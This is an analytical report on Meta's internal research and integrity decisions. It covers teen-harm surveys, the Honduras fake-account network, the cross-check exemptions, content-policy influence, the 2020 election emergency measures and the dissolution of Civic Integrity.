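Meta later worked with outside academics, including Allcott, on a larger version of the experiment, in which people left Facebook or Instagram for six weeks before the 2020 presidential election. Mood improved by 0.06 standard deviations among those who left Facebook and 0.04 among those who left Instagram, according to results published in 2025. An exploratory analysis traced the Instagram effect mainly to women under 25. Participants in this experiment also knew which group they were in, so expectations may account for some of the improvement. If Mercury's pilot had found effects of this size, "buried causal evidence" would overstate a fairly modest finding, but the result would still have been worth knowing for a product with billions of users.

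The districts' most serious charge is that Facebook misled the Senate. In December 2020 senators asked Facebook in writing whether it could determine if increased use among teenage girls had any correlation with signs of depression. Facebook answered "No", and gave the same answer about anxiety. The districts contrast these answers with the Mercury slides from three months earlier.

The 2018 survey is better evidence for the charge than Mercury, because the senators had asked about teenage girls and the pilot's result, as quoted, was about people in general. Cheng and colleagues had matched users' answers about their lives to their activity logs and broken the results down by age and sex, starting at 13. Facebook could therefore also have worked out whether girls who used it more reported more signs of depression. In the month Facebook answered the Senate, one of its economists wrote that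 higher use "is correlated with worse psychological states". No ruling had settled the matter when a related case brought by American states headed towards trial in 2026. In its *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment*, the federal court in Northern California declined to decide whether any specific statement by Meta was deceptive.

### Béjar's survey of bad experiences

Arturo Béjar ran the engineering group responsible for users' safety at Facebook from 2009 to 2015. He returned in 2019 as a consultant to Instagram's wellbeing team because his teenage daughter and her friends kept getting unwanted sexual advances on the app. In his testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar* (2023), he recalled that almost all the tools his group had built for teenagers were gone and that nobody on the new team knew about them.

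Béjar's team surveyed users about what had happened to them on Instagram in the previous seven days. Staff called the survey BEEF, for "Bad Emotional Experience Feedback", according to The Record. The worst figures Béjar gave executives were those for the youngest users.

| Experience in the past seven days | Share of users aged 13 to 15 |
|---|---|
| Negative comparison with others | 39.4% |
| Target of bullying | 21.8% |
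| Unwanted sexual advances, first estimate | 24.4% |
| Unwanted sexual advances, revised estimate | 13% |

The Washington Examiner's *Meta whistleblower testifies that executives failed to react to teenage struggles* also reports that 26% of users under 16 had seen hostility towards someone because of their race, religion or identity. An earlier Instagram survey, in October 2019, found that teenagers had significantly more bad experiences than adults in 11 of the 18 problem areas it covered.

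To his credit, Béjar reported the revision himself, but the estimate fell by almost half, which is a reason to be careful with the other first estimates. Respondents may also place an event from last month in the past week, and people with a grievance may be more likely to answer. Even a large error would leave a serious problem. If the true share were 6.5%, half the revised figure, about one child in 15 would receive an unwanted sexual advance in a given week.

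Béjar sent his analysis to Zuckerberg, Sandberg, Mosseri and other senior leaders on 5 October 2021, the day Haugen testified to the Senate. He wrote that 51% of Instagram users said they had a bad experience in any given week. Of those, 1% reported the content to the company, and 2% of those who reported it got it removed. At these rates, about one in 10,000 users has a bad experience in a given week and gets the content taken down.

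Béjar testified that Sandberg replied with sympathy for his daughter but no concrete ideas. Mosseri asked for a meeting. Zuckerberg did not answer, which Béjar could not remember happening before. Béjar gave this account two years later, and most of it could be checked against the emails.

### Why the survey and the prevalence figures disagreed

The company's public reports gave a much more reassuring picture, because they relied on prevalence, which counts rule-breaking views and not the people who see them. Suppose that prevalence on Instagram is 0.05%, or one view in 2,000, and that a girl sees 2,000 posts a week. If each view is independent of the others, the chance that she meets at least one rule-breaking post is

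1 − (1 − 0.0005)²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

A company can accurately report that 99.95% of views contain no prohibited content even though most of its users see some every week.

In practice, views aren't independent. Software may show people more of what they already look at, and bullies tend to pick on the same people repeatedly. If all views of rule-breaking posts went to a tenth of users, each of them would see about ten such posts a week and everyone else would see none, but prevalence would still be 0.05%. Prevalence therefore can't show how many people get hurt or how badly, though it can show whether moderators are removing a larger share of what the rules forbid.

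Many bad experiences also break no rule, so they never enter the prevalence figure. When Béjar ran the earlier safety group, well over 90% of the problems people reported did not violate company policy. In half of the cases teenagers rated as most intense, the post looked harmless to the staff who reviewed it. "See you at school tomorrow," for example, may be a threat that only the recipient would recognize. Even a vulgar sexual message to a child did not necessarily break Instagram's rules, according to an Associated Press report that Fortune carried.

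Béjar wanted a button that let teenagers mark a message as unwanted and give a reason, such as "it's gross", and he wanted companies to publish the results of surveys like his every quarter. He did not ask for stricter rules or more moderators. He had some evidence that teenagers would use such a button. At Facebook, 11% of 13- and 14-year-olds had completed the first version of a questionnaire about what was upsetting them. After his team rewrote it in language that teenagers had helped to choose, 82% completed it, even though the new version had more steps. He also found that about 90% of the people who had posted the reported content had not meant to upset anyone, so he proposed telling them privately before punishing them. He wrote that in September 2023 he could still find no way for a minor to tell Instagram that a conversation contained unwanted sexual advances.

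Meta responded in court in August 2026, when the states' case came to trial with Béjar as their first witness. California's lawyer cited a 2021 internal survey in which about one in five teenagers said Instagram made them feel worse about themselves, and sizeable shares reported bullying, sexual advances and self-harm content. Meta's lawyer, Paul Schmidt, replied that 41% of teenagers in the same survey had reported positive feelings about using the platform. Canakci (2026), who reported the exchange, doesn't name the survey. Its topics match those of Béjar's survey, but the one-in-five figure also appears in Instagram's 2019 research on teenagers, so the 41% may not come from his data.

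Schmidt also disputed that social media addiction is a clinical condition. He accepted that some teenagers struggle to manage their time, and said Meta had responded in good faith with the 2018 time tools, break reminders in 2021 and more restricted accounts for teenagers in 2024. Those measures count in the company's favour on heavy use, and the 41% is a fair reply to the claim that Instagram makes most teenagers miserable. Neither is very relevant to the sexual advances, because a girl can enjoy the app and still get a message from a stranger asking for nude photographs.

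## Findings about politicians and other powerful accounts

Facebook took nearly a year to delete fake accounts that promoted the president of Honduras, even though removing them would have had almost no effect on engagement. Sophie Zhang, the data scientist who found the accounts, described the delay to the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on the Draft Online Safety Bill in October 2021, a week before Haugen testified there. The committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2021) records a different obstacle from the one Instagram's researchers usually met, because staff time was short and the people who benefited from the fake accounts ran the Honduran government.

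### Fake supporters in Honduras

Zhang joined Facebook in January 2018 to work on fake engagement, which mostly meant spam. She looked for political manipulation in her spare time. This work fell within her team's broad remit, but nobody expected her to do it.

Zhang was looking for inauthentic activity, which is different from misinformation. Using thousands of fake accounts to say that cats are adorable breaks Facebook's rules, even though the message is harmless. In her experience, most misinformation came from real people who believed it, while fake accounts mostly made ordinary political messages look more popular than they were.

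Over six weeks in June and July 2018, 59,100 users liked posts by President Juan Orlando Hernández of Honduras, and more than 78% of them were not real people, according to figures from Zhang in Time. She found that his staff were directly involved in the fake activity. Much of the network consisted of Pages, the public profiles that Facebook offers to businesses and organisations. One person can run many Pages, and the operators gave theirs false names and stock photos to make them look like ordinary users.

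Zhang testified that Facebook took nine months to start an investigation and eleven and a half to act. Counting back from the announcement, which The Star (2019) dates to 25 July, gives this approximate timeline:

- August 2018: Zhang reports the network.
- May 2019: Facebook starts to investigate.
- 25 July 2019: Facebook announces that it has removed the network.
- Soon afterwards: the network returns, according to Zhang.

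Gleicher (2019), Facebook's head of cybersecurity policy, made the announcement in *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior in Thailand, Russia, Ukraine and Honduras*. He listed 181 accounts and 1,488 Pages, which had about 120,000 followers and had spent more than $23,000 on advertising. He linked some of the activity to people who managed social media for the Honduran government, which confirms the most serious part of Zhang's account. He credited an internal investigation but didn't mention when anyone had first reported the network, so readers could easily have assumed that Facebook had acted quickly.

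During the wait, Zhang had briefed Guy Rosen, the vice president of integrity. She said everyone agreed the situation was terrible but disagreed about what to do and how much priority it deserved. The committee's chair suggested that Facebook might have wanted to keep the engagement the fake accounts produced. Zhang rejected this because the network was tiny next to Facebook's billions of users, and she doubted the idea had crossed anyone's mind. She guessed that the main reason for the delay was the time a takedown required, perhaps along with reluctance to confront a president. She couldn't know her superiors' motives, but her guess is more credible because she rejected the chair's more damaging explanation.

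She had also noticed that fake accounts were often easier to remove if they had no direct link to a politician. Evidence that a government ran a network made the case more serious but also seems to have slowed the response.

Complaints from outside the company got faster attention. Zhang said most investigations began with one, perhaps from an intelligence agency, an opposition party or a charity. If Facebook didn't act, an outsider could threaten to tell the New York Times that the company thought their country was unimportant. As an employee, Zhang couldn't apply the same pressure. Before Britain's 2019 election, by contrast, she received about six urgent requests to investigate accounts posting "I support Boris 100%" under the prime minister's posts. The accounts belonged to real Britons pretending to be bots as a joke.

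### How Facebook ranked countries

Platformer's *The tier list* describes the Civic Summit, a meeting at the end of 2019 where Facebook's leaders told integrity staff which countries' elections the company would invest in protecting and which it would not. Brazil, India and the United States were in "tier zero", the highest priority. For these countries, Facebook set up war rooms to monitor the network continuously, built dashboards and alerted local election officials to problems. Business Insider lists Germany, Iran, Israel and Italy among the countries in tier one, the next level down.

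A company with limited staff has to rank countries, and the three in tier zero have nearly two billion inhabitants between them. But the value of another investigator also depends on how many people are already looking. The hundredth person assigned to American elections might find little that the others had missed, while Zhang, working alone in her spare time, found a network run by a president's staff. Most of her discoveries were in poorer countries, and she thought this was because nobody had yet found the easy cases there. Richer countries got more of Facebook's attention and had stronger institutions that could spot and report suspicious networks.

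The company later described a different ranking, based on the risk of offline violence. Meta's *Our Approach to Maintaining a Safe Online Environment in Countries at Risk* (2021) explains that staff reviewed countries every six months, using regional experts, the platform's own data and more than 60 outside sources on matters such as armed conflict and democracy. The company had also hired moderators in 12 new languages that year, including Haitian Creole and Kirundi. This ranking is a sensible way to decide where incitement is most dangerous, but it might give a low priority to a network like the one in Honduras, which made a president look popular without threatening anyone.

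Zhang thought such networks did harm even when they were peaceful. She compared them to the crowds that communist governments used to bus in for speeches. A dictator who wanted 100,000 people in a square had to find 100,000 people, and they could turn on him, as the crowd did at Nicolae Ceaușescu's last speech. Online, a few people can pretend to be a crowd, with no risk that it will turn on the leader.

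### Zhang's memo and Facebook's reply

For most of her time at Facebook, nobody formally refused Zhang's requests. She suspected that people didn't want to go on record with an answer that would make them look bad. If she was right, leaked documents will understate how often the company declined to act on such findings, because in many cases someone simply didn't reply. At the end of 2019 or the start of 2020, she was finally told outright to stop her political work and concentrate on her assigned projects or lose her job.

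Facebook fired her in September 2020 for poor performance, which she blamed on the time she had spent investigating political manipulation. The Taipei Times (2021) reported that she posted a 7,800-word memo on the company's internal forum on her last day. She described governments using fake accounts in Azerbaijan and Honduras, and coordinated manipulation in India and Ecuador whose organisers she could not identify. Willison (2020), in *15th September 2020*, notes that she gave up her severance pay to speak out, and quotes her complaint about having "immense influence in my spare time" with no oversight.

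The Week's *Former Facebook data scientist details how company 'ignored' manipulation* quotes a Facebook spokesperson's reply that the company had "built specialized teams, working with leading experts, to stop bad actors". This was true, and Gleicher's notice of four separate operations removed within about a week is evidence of it. But Zhang objected to how those teams chose their cases. She wrote that Facebook tended to act on activity that threatened its public image ahead of activity that threatened elections. By May 2021, according to the Taipei Times, Facebook had not disputed the facts of her story.

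Facebook had good reason not to let one data scientist decide by herself whether a president was cheating. A false accusation against a government would be a serious mistake, so specialists should check the evidence first. That is a reason to investigate carefully, but it doesn't justify waiting nine months to start.

### Cross-check

Facebook also had a formal system, called cross-check or XCheck, that gave posts by politicians, celebrities and other well-known people an extra review before the company enforced its rules against them. Horwitz revealed the system's size in the first article of the Facebook Files. Tech Policy Press' *Examining Meta’s Cross-Check Program* quotes his finding that it exempted high-profile users "from some or all" of the platform's rules.

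Facebook's software could automatically remove an ordinary user's post if it flagged the post as breaking the rules, but the same post from an account in cross-check could stay up until someone had looked at it again. Some accounts had stronger protection because Facebook had "whitelisted" them, which effectively exempted them from punishment (DeMastri, 2022). According to Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board finds cross-check puts 'business concerns' ahead of human rights*, cross-check included millions of accounts and allowed billions of views of posts that Facebook would otherwise have taken down.

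Meta's *Requesting Oversight Board Guidance on Our Cross-Check System* (2021) gives a reasonable purpose for the system, which was to prevent over-enforcement, meaning action against posts that break no rule. The Oversight Board, the outside body that Facebook had set up to rule on individual content decisions, said Meta was making about 100 million enforcement attempts a day. In a statement quoted by TipRanks, the Board pointed out that even 99% accuracy would mean a million mistakes a day. A wrongly deleted post by a head of state or a large newspaper could keep important information from many people.

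But the same accuracy figure implies that the delay could do harm. Suppose the software flags 1,000 posts by protected accounts and is right about 990 of them, and each post gets 50,000 views while it waits for a second review (the 1,000 and 50,000 are invented).

| | Posts | Views during the wait |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged correctly | 990 | 49.5 million |
| Flagged by mistake | 10 | 0.5 million |

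Leaving every post up during the review preserves half a million views of legitimate posts but allows 49.5 million views of posts that break the rules. The software may make more mistakes with prominent accounts, for example because newspapers publish pictures of violence to report on it. Even if it were wrong about half of these posts, the delay would allow as many views of prohibited posts as of legitimate ones. For the most serious violations, Meta could hide the post during the review and restore it if the software was wrong.

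After the Journal's article, Nick Clegg, the policy executive, asked the Oversight Board to examine cross-check. The Board accepted the request in October 2021 and published its opinion in December 2022. It agreed that a system for preventing mistakes had value, but objected that cross-check let severely violating content stay on the platform and that Meta was neither monitoring nor reducing the resulting harm to human rights. It concluded that the system was "neither designed nor implemented" in a way that met Meta's human rights responsibilities or values. Engadget reports that the Board had earlier accused Meta of not being "fully forthcoming" about cross-check, which had come up in the case about Donald Trump's suspension.

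The lack of monitoring is especially hard to excuse because integrity staff already tracked prevalence and could have counted the views of violating posts that cross-check allowed. Meta deserves some credit for requesting a review that was likely to embarrass it, though it did so only after a leak. It later said its changes would make the system "more effective, accountable and equitable". Meta still had a special review for listed accounts in April 2024, when it renamed Early Response Secondary Review to Secondary Sensitive Entity Review.

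A trial in Santa Fe in September 2026 touched on whether Facebook had misled the public about such exemptions. New Mexico accused the company of deceiving users, mainly about privacy after the Cambridge Analytica scandal. It also claimed that Facebook had favoured certain accounts and let violent or inaccurate posts spread. The jury found against Facebook on privacy. But according to ETV Bharat's *New Mexico Jury Finds Facebook Liable For Deceiving Users About Privacy Protections* (2026), jurors decided the state had not proved that Facebook made false claims about removing harmful content.

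Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds* gives a different impression, reporting 26 wilful lies on subjects including hate speech and misinformation. Both reports could be right if the jury accepted some of the state's claims on these subjects and rejected others. ETV Bharat mentions no separate finding about favoured accounts, so its report doesn't show whether Facebook deceived anyone about cross-check.

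### The memo on political influence

The cross-check program protected people because of who they were. *Political Influences on Content Policy*, a memo that a departing Facebook data scientist posted in December 2020, gives examples of staff also intervening in individual cases. The data scientist argued that the employees who wrote and enforced content rules should be separate from those who dealt with governments.

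Outside fact-checking organisations rated posts, but Facebook could still declare that a post was opinion, exempt a publisher from the "repeat offender" label for sharing false news, or apply special rules for politicians and newsworthy posts. In early 2020, public policy staff challenged several of these labels, mostly on behalf of large conservative publishers and commentators, including Breitbart, PragerU and Charlie Kirk. Nieman Lab's *What We're Reading* quotes a Washington Post report that Joel Kaplan's public policy team had also defended a "white list" exempting Breitbart and other selected publishers from the rules on false news.

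If most repeat offenders were conservative, most of the challenges would be about conservatives even under fair rules, so the stated reasons are better evidence of favouritism than the imbalance is. One employee argued for a publisher by calling it "extremely sensitive" and noting that it hadn't hesitated to complain in public about alleged bias, reasons that have nothing to do with whether its articles were true.

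Another case began in 2019, when the anti-abortion group Live Action posted a video claiming that abortion is never medically necessary. The fact-checking organisation Health Feedback rated this false. Live Action protested, and Republican senators complained to Facebook. Facebook then complained to the International Fact-Checking Network, which oversees fact-checkers, that those who checked the video had ties to advocacy groups. Facebook also made the post ineligible for fact-checking, relying on a draft policy that it apparently never released. The network upheld the rating but agreed that the fact-checkers should have disclosed their ties. The exemption was apparently still in effect in December 2020, and Live Action kept posting the claim.

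The Wall Street Journal had reported that Facebook's head of public policy in India opposed labelling a politician a "dangerous individual" for his hate speech. A spokesman confirmed that she had raised concerns about the political fallout, but said this "wasn't the sole factor" in letting him stay on the platform. The author noted that the decision had been under discussion for six months.

Senior executives, sometimes including Zuckerberg, also decided whether posts by prominent people broke the rules, as they did several times with Trump's posts in 2020. The author asked why executives needed to be involved if the task was to apply a written policy. One answer is that rules need interpretation, and a company might reasonably want its top executives to take responsibility for a decision about a president. But users can't predict or challenge an interpretation that depends on who is posting.

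### Whether to separate the two jobs

Support for a separation was strong among integrity staff. In June 2020, an engineering lead for Civic Integrity wrote that Facebook forced members of the policy organisation "to simultaneously optimize for two goals". They had to apply Zuckerberg's principles on speech clearly and consistently while anticipating how each decision would affect governments and the business. Another employee had heard from many people on the content policy team that they felt pressure to match their recommendations to politicians' interests. They blamed this on being in the same organisation as the public policy team. According to the memo, directors in integrity had also openly called for excluding public policy staff from these decisions.

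Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, thought the problem was worse outside the United States. He wrote that the heads of local policy teams usually came from the ruling party and rarely from disadvantaged ethnic, religious or caste groups. If so, the person who explained a country's politics to Facebook's headquarters would often have ties to its government.

The company defended keeping the jobs together by citing the policy staff's knowledge of local politics and regulation. The argument is stronger than the memo makes it, because a takedown could also lead a government to block Facebook, and the government's opponents may then lose their best means of reaching the public. Someone at Facebook had to consider those opponents before provoking their government. Zhang had also found a network run by Azerbaijan's government that harassed the opposition. When she made this public, the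 opposition leader Ali Karimli thanked Zuckerberg for the platform and asked only that Facebook hire someone who spoke Azeri.

But that person doesn't need a veto. Under the memo's proposal, public policy staff would manage relationships with governments and explain decisions to them, while a separate team decided how to enforce the rules. That team could still ask policy staff for advice. A commenter pointed out that Twitter kept the two functions apart, and according to the author, Facebook did the same when enforcing its advertising rules. The author suspected that the company preferred the existing arrangement because politicians asked for favours and the policy team could grant them. If so, giving advice alone might not have been enough for the policy team.

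Separation would probably have helped most in the fact-checking cases. Live Action could still have appealed on the grounds that the fact-checkers had undisclosed ties, but the senators' complaint would have reached employees with no say in the outcome. In India, the head of public policy could have warned about the fallout without also influencing the decision.

Separation would have done less for Honduras. Zhang testified in favour of it, but mostly attributed her own problem to priorities. She had already reached Rosen, who ran integrity for the whole company, and even his agreement didn't get investigators assigned. A more independent team with the same number of staff might have given Honduras the same low priority. To act sooner, it would have needed people to assign to small countries and the authority to open a case without persuading another department that the case mattered.

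A reorganisation also couldn't limit Zuckerberg. Kaplan's objections to Sparing Sharing had succeeded because Zuckerberg accepted most of them. Two former employees also told BuzzFeed News that his preference for a "more nuanced policy" had delayed the removal of right-wing militant groups such as the Oath Keepers. The Oversight Board was independent of him, but the memo's author noted that it probably had no authority over ranking, repeat-offender labels or the designation of dangerous individuals.

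The bill before the parliamentary committee relied partly on companies assessing their own risks. Zhang warned that this would reward companies for looking less, since they wouldn't have to report problems they didn't find. She suggested that Parliament have the regulator, Ofcom, test the platforms by posting prohibited material under controlled conditions and measuring how much of it each company caught.

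## The 2020 election and the break-up of Civic Integrity

Many of the employees who wanted to separate content rules from government relations worked in or near Civic Integrity, a team of roughly 300 led by Samidh Chakrabarti. TIME reported that the team's members shared an informal oath to put the public's interest before Facebook's. In early 2020 the team defined its mission as strengthening societies by making the company's platforms "safe and trusted for civic engagement".

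Frances Haugen, who had joined Facebook to work on civic misinformation, described the team's structure to the House committee that investigated the January 6th attack on the US Capitol (*Continued Interview of Frances Haugen*, 2021). She said one group built software for the war rooms that Facebook ran during elections. Others trained classifiers to recognise voter suppression, kept records of who counted as a politician, or looked for accounts that were secretly acting together. The team's projects went through a weekly meeting called the Civic Integrity Launch Review.

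The oath gave the team no extra authority, and its members still needed approval from executives responsible for the company's growth. People also disagree about what the public interest is, especially in politics. But the oath did commit staff to putting the public interest ahead of the company's when the two conflicted, as they did several times around the 2020 election.

### Posts that users called "bad for the world"

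Three weeks after the election, *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) described a set of experiments that Facebook's engineers and data scientists called "P(Bad for the World)", where P stands for probability. The company had asked users whether particular posts were good or bad for the world, and found that users were more likely to rate widely seen posts as bad.

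The team used the ratings to train a model that predicted which posts users would call bad, and demoted those posts in News Feed. In early tests, this reduced the visibility of objectionable posts, but people also opened Facebook less often. Executives closely watched the number of these visits, which the company called "sessions". According to an internal summary, "the results were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions," so the team tried something else.

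In a second experiment, the team demoted a larger set of posts, but less strongly. Users saw more objectionable posts than in the first experiment, and neither their visits nor their time on the site fell. Facebook approved this version.

The reporters give no figures for the size of these effects, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose 1,000 posts would normally get 1,000 views each. The strong version cuts views by 80% on the 50 posts the model rates worst, and the weak version cuts them by 30% on the worst 100. The model is right about 45 of the first 50 posts but only 30 of the next 50, because its predictions for those are less certain.

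| | Strong demotion | Weak demotion |
|---|---|---|
| Posts demoted | 50 | 100 |
| Views lost by each post | 800 | 300 |
| Views lost by posts users would call bad | 36,000 | 22,500 |
| Views lost by other posts | 4,000 | 7,500 |

In this example, the weak version prevents fewer views of bad posts and takes more views from harmless ones. Real results would depend on the model's accuracy, but acting on more posts usually means more mistakes.

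The summary gave the fall in visits as the reason for changing course, although there was also a respectable argument for caution. Users might call a post bad for the world because it brought bad news, such as an accurate report of a police killing, and a partisan might say the same of any article that helped the other side. Joe Osborne, a Facebook spokesman, told Roose and colleagues that the company never changed News Feed "solely" because of the effect on time spent. That is compatible with the summary, since Facebook also cared about the bad posts. In terms of the formula that a departing data scientist proposed that December, Facebook wanted to show people fewer of them but would give up almost no engagement to do so.

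Policy executives blocked or limited two other proposals because both would have mainly affected the right, according to people familiar with the discussions. The executives reportedly vetoed "correct the record", which would have told people when they had interacted with a false story and sent them to a fact-check. They reportedly restricted the other proposal to groups. It was to demote "hate bait", meaning posts that break no rule but attract many hateful comments.

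Guy Rosen, the vice president of integrity, denied this. He said the first tool had worked less well than hoped, and that with the second, people could sabotage a publisher's page by filling it with toxic comments. The sabotage objection is good, although the same people could also join a group and post hateful comments there.

### What the break-glass measures did

Facebook was willing to interfere much more strongly with its own ranking if the change was temporary. Before the election, it prepared a list of emergency steps that staff called "break the glass" measures. Michigan Public's *How the 'Stop the Steal' movement outwitted Facebook* (2021), an NPR article based on leaked documents, describes many of them, and Rosen described others in his reply to the leak.

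| Measure | How it worked | After the election |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on group invitations | At most 100 a day per member | Cut to 30 as "Stop the Steal" groups grew |
| Fewer group suggestions | Facebook tried to stop recommending political groups | Kept, and later made permanent |
| Demotion of likely incitement | Posts that software thought might incite violence reached fewer people | Eased |
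| Brake on deep reshares | Political posts spread less far beyond the original poster's friends | Temporary |
| Higher weight for authoritative news | Publishers with high quality scores ranked higher | Introduced days after the vote; temporary |
| Removal at lower confidence | Software deleted posts it was less sure about, before anyone reviewed them | Unclear |

The news measure relied on "news ecosystem quality", a secret score that Facebook gave publishers based on signs of journalistic quality. The score normally had little influence on the feed. In the days after the vote, employees showed Mark Zuckerberg that false claims about discarded ballots and rigged counts were among the most popular news stories on the site, and he agreed to give the score more weight. Employees told Roose and colleagues that CNN, NPR and the New York Times then became much more visible, and hyperpartisan pages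 such as Breitbart and Occupy Democrats became less visible.

An outside count makes the effect look less dramatic. Media Matters, a liberal group that monitors conservative media, counted interactions with political pages for the 20 days before the election and the 20 days after. Daily interactions rose about 15% both for pages with no political leaning and for left-leaning pages, and right-leaning pages still led both groups on every day but one between 14 October and 23 November. The comparison is imperfect because it measures clicks and comments instead of views, an election draws attention to every kind of page, and Zuckerberg approved the change several days into the second period. The count does suggest that partisan pages still did very well on what some employees saw as "a calmer Facebook".

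At a staff meeting the week after the election, workers asked whether the "nicer news feed" could stay. Rosen told reporters that there had never been a plan to make the changes permanent. Facebook (2020) sounded more open in its written answers to senators on 23 December, saying it was still evaluating whether any of its election measures should remain.

The company argued for ending the emergency measures because they were blunt. For example, software that normally deletes a post only when it is 95% sure that the post incites violence might delete at 80% in an emergency. It would catch more real threats, but up to one in five of the additional deletions could be a joke, a news report or a song lyric. Andy Stone, another spokesman, made a similar point about deep reshares, saying the brake reduced them "with equal strength" whether they were harmful or benign.

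That argument is stronger against some measures than others. A limit on reshares deletes nothing, and anyone can still share a post with their friends. The data scientist who proposed controls on deep reshares in April 2019 estimated that they would reduce political misinformation in links by 25% and in photos by half. He also found that deep reshares accounted for nearly half of the views of a video doctored to make Nancy Pelosi seem drunk. Many integrity staff wanted to keep some of the measures for longer or permanently, and a former employee said that leaders resisted keeping the limit on reshares.

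### When Facebook switched them off

The measures ended at different times. In October 2021 Rosen wrote that Facebook had turned some off gradually, as signals such as spikes in reported posts returned to their earlier levels, and had left many on through the inauguration on 20 January. Stone said the measures "we did need" stayed in place well into February. An Associated Press article in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reported that Facebook had rolled back as many as 22 of the measures at some point. On 6 January, as the crowd entered the Capitol, Facebook hurried to restore many it had dropped.

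These accounts are compatible, since Facebook could have kept "many" measures and dropped 22 others. It matters more whether relaxing them was reasonable. A data scientist who left in December wrote that user reports of violence and incitement had peaked at about 50,000 a day after the election, compared with more than 125,000 during that summer's protests over the police killing of George Floyd. By that measure, the emergency was smaller than expected and had passed.

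But user reports are a poor signal for private groups, because someone who has joined a group to fight a supposedly stolen election is unlikely to report another member for threatening the people they blame. Other internal evidence was more worrying. In a planning document of 11 December, integrity staff wrote that they had seen more calls for civil war and for taking up arms, particularly in the United States and Ethiopia. They planned to develop a policy on such calls in the first half of 2021.

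Staff were also reconsidering a limit on group invitations. In a note dated 10 December, which Haugen interpreted for investigators, they wrote that election and protest groups had "died down" and that most groups affected by the limit now involved sales or holiday parties. They proposed applying it to people inviting friends they had added within the past three days. Haugen said she did not know the document well, but pointed out that an organiser who had added friends in November would have escaped the limit.

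### The reorganisation of December 2020

On 2 December, five weeks before the riot, Facebook told staff that it was breaking up Civic Integrity. The Information reported that Chakrabarti was on leave and would be expected to look for a new role when he returned. Haugen said the vast majority of his staff ended up in one umbrella group within Rosen's organisation, Central Integrity. She got a new boss and moved to counter-espionage, where she worked with former FBI agents.

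It is less clear who made the decision. In a press account excerpted by Nieman Lab, former employees blamed management, which they said had grown tired of the team's criticism, but they did not single out an executive. Rosen is the obvious candidate because he gained the staff, but he would probably have needed Zuckerberg's agreement to split up the team responsible for elections.

Osborne told BuzzFeed News that Facebook made the change because integrity "touches everything we do". He said the company still had people dedicated to elections and would extend the civic team's work to other areas. Companies often reorganise for this reason, and it had some merit, because the tools Civic Integrity built for finding coordinated accounts could also help against health misinformation or fraud. Facebook had already reshuffled the team once that year, after the Iowa caucuses in February.

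The drawback of spreading experts across a company is that it weakens their influence. Three hundred people with their own leader and a weekly review could object to a decision as a group. If the same people sit in twenty teams, each with other targets to meet, executives can much more easily overrule them one at a time. Facebook could have lent staff to other departments, or trained people there, and still kept the team. This makes the former employees' explanation plausible, though it doesn't prove that executives wanted to silence anyone.

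Haugen gave investigators another possible motive. She had heard in a meeting that the company funded the team from its antitrust budget, because a badly handled election might lead the government to break Facebook up. If that was true, the team was worth less to Facebook after the election. She had no document to support this, and the Federal Trade Commission and 48 attorneys general sued the company on antitrust grounds that same month.

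### Those who left, and Haugen's decision

At least four people in integrity roles left in the weeks around the break-up, and BuzzFeed News obtained their farewell notes. Nick Inzucchi, a product designer in Civic Integrity, thought the company relied too heavily on software. He described its guiding vision as "perfect, fair, omniscient robots owned by Mark Zuckerberg" overseeing all human discussion.

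A data scientist who had worked on violence and incitement wrote that the company kept rewarding the pages that produced the hatred their team was trying to remove. A colleague had prevented another 500,000 views a day of hateful posts in English, but far more people than that had seen one post by Donald Trump, "when the looting starts, the shooting starts", which Facebook left up. A third employee, a data scientist who had been at the company for more than five years, had seen "a dozen proposals" for measuring the quality of posts get diluted or killed because they would have affected conservatives more.

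These notes are more about the company's priorities than the reorganisation, so they can't show that the break-up drove people out. People who resign in protest are also an unrepresentative sample. But the notes include some praise for Facebook's work. The data scientist who worked on violence praised its real-time monitoring, thought it had prevented several events like the fatal shootings in Kenosha that August, and recommended doubling the integrity staff. Morale was also poor among those who stayed. In an internal survey that autumn, about half of employees thought Facebook had a positive effect on the world, down from roughly three-quarters earlier in the year.

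Haugen stayed, but began talking to Jeff Horwitz of the Wall Street Journal. At a conference in 2022, she told him that she had contacted him on the day Facebook dissolved the team. She also agreed that he had approached her first, so she was probably answering an earlier message (transcript in Hendrix, 2022, *Facebook Whistleblower Frances Haugen and WSJ Reporter Jeff Horwitz Reflect*).

She explained the timing with an idea from her business degree, that a large organisation changes when its leaders pick a group to go first and protect it. She had seen Civic Integrity as that group, and took its break-up as a sign that Facebook had lost faith in the effort and that "we need help from outside".

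Her main fear was for countries where most people use the internet through Facebook. She believed 10 or 20 million lives were at stake over the next 20 years, though she gave no calculation for this figure. She cared less about the research on teenagers, which made her famous. She copied many of the documents in a hurry in her last weeks at Facebook, after learning that the company would not let her keep working from Puerto Rico, where she had moved for her health.

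Haugen gave this account two years later, after she had often told her story in public, but it fits the known dates. The motive it describes is more ordinary than the ones her admirers or Facebook suggested. She had watched colleagues try to change the company from within and concluded that they no longer could.

### How "Stop the Steal" grew

A former member of Civic Integrity told TIME that the break-up made it harder for Facebook to respond to 6 January, because many people left and the remaining teams had much less power. An internal task force studied how the movement behind the riot used Facebook and finished its review in March 2021. BuzzFeed News' *Hindsight Is 20/20* revealed the findings.

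Kylie Jane Kremer, a pro-Trump activist, started the first "Stop the Steal" group on election night. It gained more than 300,000 members within a day, and Facebook removed it on 5 November because of calls for violence. Copies quickly replaced it. The task force wrote that nearly all of Facebook's fastest-growing groups at the time belonged to the movement.

The growth came from a small number of people. In the largest of these groups, 137 "super-inviters", who had each invited more than 500 people, brought in 67% of the members. They coordinated with each other, lied about where they were and set up spare groups in case Facebook closed the first ones.

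Facebook had spent much of its effort on a different danger, its own recommendations. In 2019 a researcher created an account for "Carol", an invented conservative mother, and within a week Facebook recommended a page about the QAnon conspiracy theory to her. So before the election the company tried to stop recommending political groups. That was sensible, but Just Security's *Insiders' View of the January 6th Committee's Social Media Investigation*, written by investigators for the committee, concludes that recommendations were not the reason these groups grew.

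Facebook's design still helped the inviters. Haugen explained that someone invited to a group could see its posts in News Feed for 30 days without accepting, and that reacting to a post counted as following the group. She believed, but was not certain, that this was still true in January. An organiser with 1,000 contacts could therefore show a group's posts to people who had never asked for them.

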